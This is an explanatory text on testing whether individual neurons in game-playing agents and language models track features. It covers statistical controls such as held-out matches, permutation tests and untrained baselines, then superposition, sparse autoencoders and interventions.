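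The confusion table describes only one threshold, so a report should also plot the full distributions of activations. Gale and colleagues used jitterplots, which draw one point per example, with the activation on the horizontal axis and an arbitrary height to keep the points from overlapping. The plots made the problem with the Monarch neuron obvious, because Monarchs appeared across its whole range of activations, including 72 at exactly zero.

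Histograms should show raw counts as well as proportions. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of research papers, and its activations on titles and on other text looked well separred when plotted as proportions. The raw counts showed that titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were such a small share of the non-title text that they were barely visible in the plot of proportions.

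## Checking that the result is not chance

The 450,000 steps provide less evidence than 450,000 independent samples would, because they come from only 100 matches and each step is nearly a copy of the one before. The search also picks the best of many neurons, so the chosen neuron tends to look better than it is.

### How many observations are there?

At 15 steps per second, a flag's status usually stays the same for hundreds of steps. A recurrent neuron also changes slowly, because it carries much of its old value forward. If the stump is right at one step, it is very likely to be right at the next, so the second step adds little information.

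As an illustration, suppose the flag's status switches 20 times per match. This divides each match into 21 stretches, or 2,100 stretches in 100 matches. If a stump is 97% accurate, the uncertainty depends on what we count as one independent observation:

| One observation is | Observations | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A step | 450,000 | 96.95% to 97.05% |
| A stretch | 2,100 | 96.3% to 97.7% |
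| A match | 100 | 93.7% to 100% |

These intervals use the standard error √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of observations. Counting each stretch, rather than each step, as one observation makes the interval about 15 times wider. The true uncertainty depends on how the errors cluster, which we can't determine from the number of switches.

The researcher can estimate the standard error of a neuron's accuracy by computing the accuracy separately for each of the 100 matches and dividing the standard deviation of these figures by √100. If they average 97.4% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the standard error is 0.4 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 96.6% to 98.2%, so the neuron's true accuracy could be above or below the 97% threshold.

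For a feature that stays the same throughout a match, such as which team the agent plays for, each match provides only one independent observation. Suppose a researcher records ten matches, five with the agent on the red team and five on the blue. Each match has a different map, and each of the agent's 512 neurons settles at a level that depends only on the map. The five matches with the highest activations can be any of 252 combinations, two of which separate the teams perfectly. Each neuron therefore has a 2 in 252 chance of separating the teams perfectly. On average, about four of the 512 neurons would be 100% accurate across the 45,000 recorded steps by chance.

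With 100 matches, a perfect score by chance is practically impossible. A single threshold is also very unlikely to follow a flag through 2,000 switches by luck. Chance is a bigger concern for features that are rare or seldom change, and for neurons that only just qualify as selective.

### The best of many neurons

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts, a standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

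A stump search has the same problem, since it tries every neuron at every useful threshold. If the team example had 50 matches on each team, the best threshold on one unrelated neuron would typically be right in about 58% of the matches. The best of 512 independent neurons would be right in about 69%, and the best result across 200 unrelated features of this kind would be about 74%. All of these stumps would be right only half the time in new matches.

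The effect is smaller for good neurons, but it can still push one's measured accuracy over the threshold. Suppose ten neurons each have a true accuracy of 96.5%, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.4 points. The highest of the ten measured accuracies will average about 97.1%, so the search would report a distinctly selective neuron even though none of the ten has a true accuracy that meets the threshold.

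### Choosing on some matches and scoring on others

The simplest remedy is to use different matches for choosing the neuron and for scoring it:

1. Set some matches aside before looking at any results, for example 50 of the 100.
2. Use the other matches to choose the neuron, the threshold and the label on each side. Settle the class weights and the exact definition of the feature here too.
3. Score that one stump on the matches set aside, and report this score.

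A researcher with few matches can divide them into three groups and score each group with a stump fitted to the other two. If the best neuron differs across the three searches, that is worth reporting, because it means the data are not enough to single out one neuron.

Each match has to stay whole, because a random split would put nearly identical steps in both sets. Splitting the match into long stretches doesn't solve the problem either. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated sessions with ten slowly drifting neurons and a behavioural variable that had nothing to do with them. He then counted how often the neurons seemed to help predict the variable on held-out parts of the same session:

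| Split within a session | False positives, variable that switches in blocks | False positives, continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Random time points | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous stretches | 54% | 92% |
| Earlier stretches predict later ones | 1% | 61% |

When Jaderberg and colleagues tested their linear probes, they did not split any match between the training and test data. Dwivedi and colleagues went further with their navigation agents by fitting classifiers on 59 episodes and testing them on 42 episodes in different rooms. Learning the layout of the training rooms would therefore not have helped a classifier in the test rooms.

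Testing on held-out matches doesn't control for trends that recur in every match. Both flags start at their bases, so "a flag is away from its base" is always false in the opening seconds. A neuron whose activation rises from the start of each match would predict this feature better than chance, even in held-out matches.

### A permutation test

A permutation test shows how well the search does when the activations and labels come from different matches:

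1. Run the full search on the real recording and note the winning neuron's score.
2. Shuffle the labels between matches, so that the activations from match 1 might go with the labels from match 37. Keep the steps within each match in their original order.
3. Run the full search again, over every neuron and threshold, and note the new winner's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Compute the p-value:

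p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The added 1s count the real pairing as one of the possible arrangements. If none of the 999 shuffles matches the real score, p is 0.001.

The researcher should repeat the whole search on the shuffled labels. If neuron 17 won on the real labels, testing only neuron 17 on the shuffled ones is unfair, because the search picked it to fit the real labels. Repeating the search gives the shuffled data the same advantage. Only the scan has to run again, not the sorting, which saves computing.

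Balanced accuracy is a better score for this test than plain accuracy. If a feature is true on only 2% of steps, all 999 shuffles would pass the 97% threshold, because always answering "no" is 98% accurate.

Every capture-the-flag match lasts 4,500 steps, so each step in one match has an exact counterpart in every other. There is no need to cut or stretch anything. The swap therefore preserves the base rate, the slow changes within each match and anything that depends on the match clock:

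| Source of the association | Does it survive the shuffle? | Can it produce a low p-value? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and labels both change slowly | Yes | No |
| Both follow the same trend from the start of a match to the end | Yes | No |
| Both differ between kinds of match | No | Yes |
| The neuron tracks the feature | No | Yes |

The third row is the main weakness. Suppose opponents take the flag more often on outdoor maps, and a neuron's activation is higher outdoors because the scenery is green. The real pairing will then beat the shuffled ones even if the neuron has nothing to do with flags. Shuffling only among matches of the same kind, such as those on outdoor maps against the same opponent, fixes this. Harris gives a similar warning about animal experiments, where recording quality and the animal's performance may both decline from one session to the next.

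Shuffling labels between matches while keeping their time steps fixed also has a drawback. The feature "the match is in its last minute" has identical labels in every match, so shuffling changes nothing and p is always 1, even if a neuron tracks the feature perfectly. To test such a neuron, the researcher would have to vary the length of the matches.

If the search covers 200 unrelated features, about ten will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. One solution is to apply each shuffle to all the features together and record the highest score across them. A neuron's real score then has to exceed nearly all of these highest scores.

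Many games vary in length, which makes swapping matches awkward. An alternative is the linear shift test from Harris's *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020). It compares the middle part of one series with the other series at every shift from −N to N steps. With N = 19, the result is significant at the 5% level if the unshifted pairing is better than all 38 shifted ones. One of the two series must be stationary, meaning that its statistics don't depend on how long the session has been running. For a flag that stays unchanged for hundreds of steps, the shifts must also be much longer than a single step for the test to have any power. Wrapping the end of a match round to its beginning avoids losing data, but Harris found that it produced many more false positives because the series jumps at the join.

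The permutation test is easy to pass because many neurons in a game-playing network have some real connection with many game features. A neuron that tracks "running home", for example, would pass the test for "holding the flag". The test rules out luck, but the held-out score is still needed to show how closely the neuron follows the feature.

### The dispute over action-value neurons

The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 study in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Both the neurons' activity and the prices drifted slowly, which violates the usual statistical tests' assumption that each time point is independent.

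An action value is the reward an animal expects from a particular action, such as choosing the left-hand option. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward change after each block of trials. Researchers estimate the two action values from the animal's choices and rewards, then look for neurons whose firing correlates with exactly one of them. Several prominent studies reported that between 10% and 40% of neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward, represent action values.

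Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, ran the standard analysis on neurons that could not represent action values. They simulated 1,000 sessions of a learner making choices, each with four blocks and about 174 trials, and arbitrarily paired these sessions with 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates wandered at random. The analysis classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, when chance should have given slightly less than 10%. It detected the same share of simulated neurons that did follow an action value.

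They then tried recordings of real neurons from other experiments, paired with simulated action values that had nothing to do with them:

| Neurons | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex (89 neurons) | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats (39 neurons) | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum | 43% |

Doubling the number of blocks did not change the false positive rate. For a neuron whose activity drifts at random, the rate should even rise with more trials, because the test treats each trial as new evidence and lowers its threshold for significance.

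Their remedy was a permutation test across sessions, which counts a neuron only if its firing correlates more strongly with the action values from its own session than with those from other sessions. The pass rate for random-walk neurons fell to about 10%, as expected by chance, while 29% of the simulated action-value neurons still passed. The standard analysis had classified 32% of 214 real neurons from an earlier basal ganglia study as action-value neurons. With the permutation test, the figure was 3.6%, and the researchers concluded that they could not detect action values in these recordings.

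They raised a second objection, which no permutation test can address. They simulated neurons that followed the animal's probability of choosing an option, in a learner that never computed action values. The standard analysis classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. These neurons were related to both estimated values, but because of noise, often only one correlation was significant. Failing to find a second correlation is weak evidence that there isn't one, and the same caution applies to calling a neuron selective for one game-state feature and not another.

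The main reply came from researchers who had recorded many of the disputed neurons. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 383 sessions from 27 rats. They accepted that the conventional test was unreliable because it classified over 10% of their simulated unrelated neurons as action-value neurons, above the 5% chance level. But when they applied the session permutation test to the real recordings, they still found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum.

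They also argued that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. The better option always switched sides at the start of a new block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials. Action values from different sessions therefore rose and fell together, or moved in opposite directions, so the comparison sessions contained some of the real signal. This is a milder form of the problem with the last-minute feature in capture the flag.

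Shin and colleagues preferred tests that scramble the timing of a neuron's slow and fast fluctuations while keeping their sizes. On simulated neurons matched to their recordings, these tests did not produce excess false positives, whereas Harris found that a similar method produced many. The strength of the slow drift could explain the difference, since the neurons in the reply had an average correlation of only about 0.2 from one trial to the next, and Harris simulated much smoother signals. An LSTM neuron recorded 15 times a second is probably closer to Harris's case, so swapping whole matches is the safer choice.

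The reply makes a convincing case that some action-value signals are real, because they passed even the test its authors considered too strict. It doesn't support the original percentages, though, and the two groups tested different recordings, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein may still be right about the recordings they tested.

Researchers who study artificial agents have a big advantage because they can record the same neuron in every match, whereas electrodes in a brain drift and lose neurons. Harris defines a correlation between two slow signals as a relationship that holds across repeats of an experiment. Using a stump with one fixed threshold over 100 matches already comes close to testing this.

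The game engine also makes it possible to use Harris's most reliable method, in which the experimenter generates one of the signals at random. A researcher could have the engine give the flag to a teammate and take it away at random times chosen before the match, then compare the neuron's score on the real schedule with its scores on hundreds of others generated by the same rule. Since nothing in the match can influence the schedule, a better score on the real one shows that the flag's status affects the neuron, either directly or through what happens next in the game.

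### Untrained agents and other training runs

Even in an untrained agent, a neuron can have a real, repeatable correlation with a feature, for example because it responds to the flag icon. To check for this, the researcher builds untrained agents with the same architecture, feeds them the frames, actions and rewards from the trained agent's matches, and runs the full search on each. The untrained agents don't play their own matches because those would be very different, and the features would have different base rates.

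*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how much this comparison can change a conclusion. The study fitted linear probes to BERT, a language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it.

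The p-value formula from the permutation test also works with untrained agents in place of shuffles. With twenty untrained agents, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, just under 0.05. Randomising only the LSTMs, while keeping the trained image-processing layers, would show whether the LSTMs need training for the neuron to appear.

Another control is to rotate the hidden state at random, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The rotation preserves all linearly decodable information, so an unregularised linear probe scores the same as before. The best stump's score, however, will usually fall if the agent concentrates the feature in one neuron. If a random mixture scores as well as the winning neuron, that neuron's score is not evidence that the feature is concentrated there.

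Training the agent again from different random weights tests whether a flag neuron is a regular result of this kind of training or an accident of one run. Neuron 17 in one agent has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, so runs should be compared by their best score for each feature. Even if a flag neuron appears in five runs out of five, the true share of runs that produce one could plausibly be as low as 55%. The 30 agents in the capture-the-flag population don't count as 30 separate runs because they copied one another's networks, so a neuron that arose once could have spread to all of them.

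Finally, the researcher can fix the neuron and its threshold, then score them on unfamiliar maps and against other opponents. A drop in balanced accuracy suggests that the neuron responded to something specific to the original matches. Jaderberg's team tested how well their agents played on maps of different sizes and in teams of one to four, but the matches they recorded for the stump search were all against Bot 3.

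| Control | Jaderberg and colleagues | Dwivedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Separate episodes for fitting and scoring | Linear probes only | Yes, for classifiers on the whole hidden state |
| Permutation test | None reported | None reported |
| Untrained network | Linear probes only | Yes, for the same classifiers |
| Repeated training runs | None reported for the neurons | None reported |
| New surroundings | Playing strength only | Yes, new rooms for the classifiers |

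Held-out scoring, the permutation test and the rotation need only the recording the search already used. Comparing against untrained agents requires replaying the matches through new networks, which also takes little compute. Repeated training takes much more, since each capture-the-flag agent trained for two billion steps.

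## When several neurons share a feature or one neuron carries several

A neuron can pass every check against chance and still be one of fifty that track the same feature. A researcher has to fit classifiers to more than one neuron to find out whether a single neuron carries the feature, several carry near-copies of it, or it is spread over many.

### Comparing one neuron with many

The comparison uses the same recording as the stump search:

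1. Fit the stump and note the winning neuron.
2. Fit linear probes to the best 2, 5 and 10 neurons, and to all of them.
3. Delete the winner's column from the table and repeat both steps.
4. Score every classifier on the same held-out matches with the same measure, such as balanced accuracy.

Here are invented results for three agents with 512 neurons each:

| Balanced accuracy | Agent with one flag neuron | Agent with near-copies | Agent with a spread-out code |
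|---|---|---|---|
| Best neuron | 97% | 97% | 72% |
| Best 2 | 97% | 98% | 80% |
| Best 5 | 98% | 99% | 90% |
| Best 10 | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| All 512 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Best neuron after deleting the winner | 70% | 97% | 71% |
| All 511 others | 75% | 99% | 99% |

A stump alone can't distinguish the first two agents. Where neurons have near-copies, it is worth repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring neuron until the best remaining score drops. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeated pruning because a search for the smallest good classifier skips neurons that duplicate each other.

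Adding neurons usually improves accuracy somewhat. If two neurons are each right 90% of the time, with independent, bell-shaped noise of equal size, their sum is right 96.5% of the time. The sum of five such neurons is right 99.8% of the time. A rise from 90% to 96% therefore shows only that the second neuron is about as good as the first.

Finding the best group is harder than finding the best neuron. An agent with 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, few enough for a computer to check one by one, but about 290 billion groups of five. Gurnee and colleagues mostly used a shortcut they call adaptive thresholding, which fits a probe to many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, and refits, repeating until k neurons remain. For small k they also used an optimisation algorithm that provably finds the best group. Taking the k neurons with the best individual scores is faster, but it can miss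 a neuron that is useful only in combination with others.

### Two poor neurons that make a perfect pair

Suppose a recording contains six equally common kinds of step. Background variation unrelated to the flag raises neuron 1's activation whenever it lowers neuron 2's.

| Teammate holds the flag? | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yes | 3 | −1 | 2 |
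| No | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| No | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| No | 1 | −3 | −2 |

No threshold on either neuron classifies more than four of the six rows correctly, so the best stump is 67% accurate. The background cancels when the two neurons are added, and a threshold of zero on the sum classifies all six rows correctly.

This example also shows why the comparison needs both the winner's own score and the score without it. Deleting neuron 1 lowers the best accuracy from 100% to 67%. Someone who looked only at that drop might conclude that neuron 1 was the flag neuron, although neuron 1 alone is barely better than guessing.

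### Collision neurons in blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known example of a feature that few neurons encode, which is whether an agent has bumped into a wall. The agents were trained to reach a given point in simulated houses without a camera or a touch sensor. They knew only the goal's location and their own position and heading, yet they reached the goal in about 95% of episodes in unfamiliar houses. They mostly did this by following walls, which requires detecting collisions. An agent can detect a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual.

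The agents' memory was an LSTM with three layers of 512 elements, which gives 3,072 numbers when both outputs and cell states are counted. A linear classifier on all of them was 98% accurate on held-out data at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision. The researchers then refitted the classifier with an L1 penalty and kept only the ten numbers with the largest weights, and accuracy was still 96%.

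The information is concentrated, but the result doesn't show that any one neuron would be enough. The ten numbers may come from as few as five LSTM elements, since Wijmans and colleagues counted outputs and cell states separately. The numbers also seem to encode more than collisions. Plotted in two dimensions, they form four clusters: collisions, forward moves without a collision, and two clusters of turns. The agent receives its previous action as an input, so it can rule out a collision whenever it has just turned. Wijmans and colleagues compare their classifier with random guessing, at 50%, but a classifier that used only the previous action would have been a more demanding comparison.

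The way an agent learns can also affect how many neurons it uses. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained Pong agents whose image-processing layers stayed at their random starting weights. In a version of Pong without randomness, only 1 to 3 of the 64 neurons in the next layer were active, compared with 55 to 64 when the image layers could learn.

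A layer can have more active neurons without encoding more separate things. One layer later, the fully trained agents had 51 active neurons but a participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the activity varies in, of only about 3.6. Agents with frozen image layers had 17 to 25 active neurons and a ratio of 10 to 14. A ratio as low as 3.6 can arise when many neurons are near-copies of one another, and in that case which neuron the stump picks means little.

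### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Here is an invented code that fits three rare events into two neurons:

| What has just happened | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
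| None of the three | 0 | 0 |
| The agent was tagged | 1 | 0 |
| A teammate scored | 0 | 1 |
| An opponent dropped the flag | 1 | 1 |

A stump for "the agent was tagged" picks neuron 1, which is active whenever the agent is tagged or an opponent drops the flag. If the two events are equally common, recall is 100% and precision is 50%. A linear probe can also use neuron 2, which is active for flag drops but not for tags. It can then identify tags perfectly by testing whether neuron 1 minus neuron 2 exceeds 0.5.

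The code fails when events coincide. If the agent is tagged just as a teammate scores, both neurons are active, as they are when an opponent drops the flag. This interference does little harm if the events are rare. In small artificial models, researchers have found that common and important features tend to have their own neurons, while rarer ones share.

Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like superposition in real language models. For each of 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security", they searched for neurons that respond to the phrase but not to either word in other pairs. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and many other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything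 else the researchers checked.

One of these polysemantic neurons, in the smallest model, responded to many things, including "prime factors". In a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those examples would have thought the neuron responded to a piece of German spelling.

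All of the phrase neurons had higher recall than precision, a pattern that fits both a polysemantic neuron and one that tracks a broader feature. To tell which, a researcher can check which other logged features are unusually common when the stump gives a false alarm. If a "teammate holds the flag" neuron gives false alarms mainly when the agent itself holds the flag, it probably tracks "my team holds the flag". If the false alarms come mainly when the agent is respawning, the neuron is more likely to be polysemantic.

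### When one neuron is enough

The same language models also had neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this is because the language of a text affects the prediction of nearly every word, which makes it useful to give that feature its own neuron and avoid interference. Two-word phrases are better suited to superposition because only one can end at any given word.

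By this reasoning, flag status is a good candidate for a neuron of its own because it lasts for many steps, affects most decisions, and overlaps in time with many other features. A brief event such as being tagged while carrying the flag is a poorer candidate. This is only an analogy, since the language-model experiments weren't designed to test the idea on games, but it fits the neurons that Jaderberg and colleagues found.

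When one neuron scores poorly but ten together score well, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different kinds of athlete, so no single neuron identified athletes in general. In capture the flag, an agent could similarly have one neuron for each opponent holding the flag. Checking which neurons are active together helps distinguish the two cases. If each neuron covers a different opponent, only one will be active at a time, whereas in superposition several would usually be active together.

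That check doesn't work when a feature requires several conditions at once. "Living female footballer" might activate three neurons together, one each for living people, women and football. The researcher then has to look at each neuron on its own, because each of the three has a simple meaning, while polysemantic neurons do not.

A larger network may replace one general neuron with several specific ones. For example, it may have one neuron for abbreviations and another for shouting instead of a single neuron for capital letters. The best stump for the general feature then performs worse, even though the network represents that feature in more detail.

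### Why look at neurons at all?

If combinations of neurons can carry features, a single neuron may be no more meaningful than any other direction in the hidden state. This is true in a purely linear network, because we could rotate a layer's activations, apply the reverse rotation in the next layer's weights, and get the same outputs from different neurons.

A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes this freedom. For example, a ReLU turns two neurons with values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The neurons therefore form what researchers call a privileged basis. The nonlinearity can make training more likely to align features with individual neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that.

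*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. Each block of a language model contains neurons with an elementwise nonlinearity, followed by a linear map that mixes them into the block's output. The researchers tested how many of these neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right verb in sentences such as "The parents are". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones working, and fixed the rest at their average values.

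A set of neurons could work as well as a set of output coordinates about 100 times larger. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. Neurons did about as well as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to find more meaningful units.

Still, 200 is far more than one. The count treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, and some units presumably find the subject rather than store whether it is plural. Even so, the researchers say a reasonably complete set contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

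### Did the flag knowledge move into one neuron?

Jaderberg and colleagues' account suggests that information about the flags moved from many neurons into one. To establish this, a researcher has to show that the other neurons lost that information.

The missing measurement is a probe on every neuron except the eventual winner. In this invented example, the scores are areas under the curve:

| Classifier | 45,000 matches | 200,000 matches, if the knowledge moved | 200,000 matches, if one neuron gained a copy |
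|---|---|---|---|
| The eventual winner alone | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All neurons | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All neurons except the winner | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The first two rows are the same in both cases, so a full probe and a stump together can't distinguish them. The saved networks should all come from the same training lineage and process the same recorded observations. The remaining score should also be compared with an untrained network's.

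A large drop in the bottom row would be strong evidence of a move, provided the winner is also accurate alone. No drop would be harder to interpret, because every neuron's next value in an LSTM can depend on the winner's current one, so traces of the flag signal may leak into the rest of the hidden state one step later. A probe can amplify a trace that is far too small to affect the agent's actions. One way to check is to replay the recordings with the winner fixed at a constant, record the other neurons again, and fit a new probe to them. If they still encode the flag, they have another source for it. Adding a little noise to the activations before probing would also help by hiding the very faint traces.

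Both things may have happened to different features, or the agent may have merely strengthened one of several existing copies. The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Starting from the neuron instead of the feature

A stump search starts with a feature and looks for a neuron that matches it, so it fails if the researcher hasn't thought of the right feature. The alternative is to start with a neuron and search for the description that best fits its activity.

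Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used decision trees to predict a neuron's activation from the game state, whereas a stump predicts a game-state feature from a neuron's activation. OthelloGPT is a language-model-style network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a tree of depth four to 6,000 games. The inputs were the state of all 64 squares (mine, yours or empty), the last move, and which discs it had flipped.

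In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Each path through a tree to a high activation is a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". Together, these three conditions make a move legal along a diagonal.

A stump would have made such a neuron look unimpressive. Suppose each of the three conditions holds a third of the time, independently, and the neuron is active only when all three do. As a detector of "D1 is theirs", it has perfect precision but only 11% recall, and its accuracy is 70%, against 67% for always answering "no". The neuron is very selective for the combination of the three conditions, but that combination wasn't on the list of features.

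The researchers also tested whether the descriptions matched what the neurons do. For one pattern that makes a square legal, they zeroed the neurons their trees had linked to it. The model's probability for that square fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of positions with the pattern, compared with 9.4% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. So the neurons contribute to the rule they seem to track, but in most positions the model had enough other information to keep the probability above that threshold without them.

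More than half of the layer's neurons fell below the 70% threshold. A tree of depth four can't express a rule with five conditions, and some neurons may be meaningful only as part of a group.

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to agents trained by reward, one to play Blackjack and another to land a simulated spacecraft in the game LunarLander. They divided each continuous quantity, such as height or speed, into four ranges, with boundaries where the agent's expected reward changed most. They then combined these ranges with "and", "or" and "not" into formulas of up to five terms, and searched for the formula that best matched when a neuron was active, as measured by intersection over union.

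Neuron 19 in the LunarLander agent matched "both legs touch the ground" with a score of 0.984, which is about as clear as such results get. Neuron 41 scored even higher, at 0.999, but its formula was much messier:

((turning one way or drifting at middling speed) and right leg off the ground) or moving fast to the right or very high up

The researchers interpret this as a detector of high-energy states, but the formula is broader than that. Its range for middling horizontal speed, −0.34 to 0.48, includes no drift, so it covers a lot of ordinary flight. If a neuron is active in most states, any formula that is true in most states will overlap with it heavily. The researchers excluded neurons active in fewer than 5% of states but mention no upper limit. Scoring the inactive states as the positive class would show whether the formula captures when neuron 41 switches off.

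A search that can combine enough terms can also fit chance patterns in the recording, so formulas need testing on held-out episodes as much as stumps do. The match between neurons and formulas also got steadily worse as the researchers made the layers wider, although all the networks solved the task. They chose a small network, with three layers of 64 neurons, partly because it was easier to interpret. The same method would probably explain fewer neurons in a larger agent.

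### Searching sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and can approximately rebuild the original activations from that list. Ideally, each number, called a feature or latent, represents one thing. A stump search can be run on latents as well as neurons, and several recent studies of board-game networks have used a very similar method.

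The usual measure is coverage. To compute it for chess, *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) turns each latent into a yes-or-no classifier with a threshold, finds the latent and threshold with the highest F1 score for each property of the board, and averages these scores. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, instead use a single relative threshold for all 192 properties of an Othello board, which can only lower the score. Coverage figures from the two definitions are therefore not comparable.

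Searching over latents gives many more chances to find a match by luck than searching over neurons. Cao and colleagues turned 512 activations into 8,192 latents and tried 11 thresholds on each, which gave about 90,000 classifiers for each board property. A fair comparison with neurons should use held-out games and include the score of the best of 8,192 random directions.

Even with so many candidates, single latents don't always match the features people expect. According to the title of a 2024 report by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, which Cao and colleagues cite, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. A linear probe on the same kind of network identifies the contents of a square with over 99% accuracy. The network does encode the board, but the autoencoders divided that information up in some other way.

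The type of autoencoder may matter. Cao and colleagues compared eight types on Othello with similar numbers of active latents (184 to 260), and the autoencoders' F1 scores for reconstructing the board ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. But *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no significant differences between its new type and four older ones on board-game tests. It suggests that the board-game networks may be too small for the test to be informative, because 150 active latents is already a large share of a 512-number activation. The autoencoders in the Othello comparison were not very sparse either.

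Single latents can also detect less obvious features. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) tested how well they classify Othello discs as stable, meaning that no later move can flip them. It counted the latents with an area under the curve above 0.8 on 104,000 board positions. That threshold is fairly low for calling a latent selective, especially for a rare feature.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, went beyond classification by amplifying latents in Maia-2, a chess network that imitates human players of a chosen strength. They used positions where the network blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones, and amplified the latents most closely associated with a relevant chess concept, such as a threat to a piece. At the weakest setting, this raised the share of positions where the network found the best move from 14.4%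 to 42.7%. Amplifying random latents raised it only to 16.3%, so the labels were useful for finding latents that matter. Retraining the output layer, which can draw on the whole internal state, raised it to 82.8%. This suggests that the chosen latents held only part of the useful information, though the comparison isn't exact because retraining also adjusts 8.2% of the network's parameters.

If several narrow latents share a feature, scoring only the best one will understate how well the autoencoder has captured it. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) accounts for this by scoring latents as a group. It studies agents that play a game of sorting objects into buckets under a hidden rule. For a concept such as "the agent chose this shape", it sets a minimum precision, keeps every latent that meets it, and measures the share of the relevant decisions that these latents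 cover together. The same measure would work for neurons. If an agent had two opponents and a precise neuron for each one carrying the flag, neither neuron would score well alone in a stump search for "an opponent holds my flag", but together they would cover nearly every case.

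## Testing whether the agent uses the neuron

Even if a neuron tracks "my teammate holds the flag" in held-out matches and has no near-copies, the agent may not use it to choose actions. The neuron's outgoing weights may be close to zero, or later layers may respond to it only in rare situations. The neuron may also reflect a decision the agent has already made, such as escorting the teammate, without influencing that decision.

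*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) builds neurons that are selective for a feature but that the network doesn't use. It adds 100 neurons to a 100-neuron recurrent network that stores two bits. Roughly 20 of the added neurons are tuned to the stored bits, so a stump could easily pick one, but they have zero weight in the computation that maintains the bits. A 5-millisecond pulse to the original neurons flips a bit, while 100 milliseconds of pulses to the added neurons does not. The added neurons have random connections to the original ones, so missing connections don't explain the difference.

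A neuron that tracks none of the logged features may also matter a great deal, because the agent may need something the researcher didn't log, such as expected reward. Or the neuron may carry background variation that a later layer subtracts from the flag neuron. Holding the first neuron constant would then disturb the flag signal, even though that neuron contains no information about the flag.

### Changing the activation

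To test whether an agent uses a neuron, the researcher changes its activation and watches what the agent does:

1. Fix the neuron at its mean activation at every step.
2. Set it to its usual "true" value when the feature is false, and to its usual "false" value when the feature is true.
3. Make changes of the same size to randomly chosen neurons.
4. In every run, measure a behaviour that the feature should govern, as well as the score.

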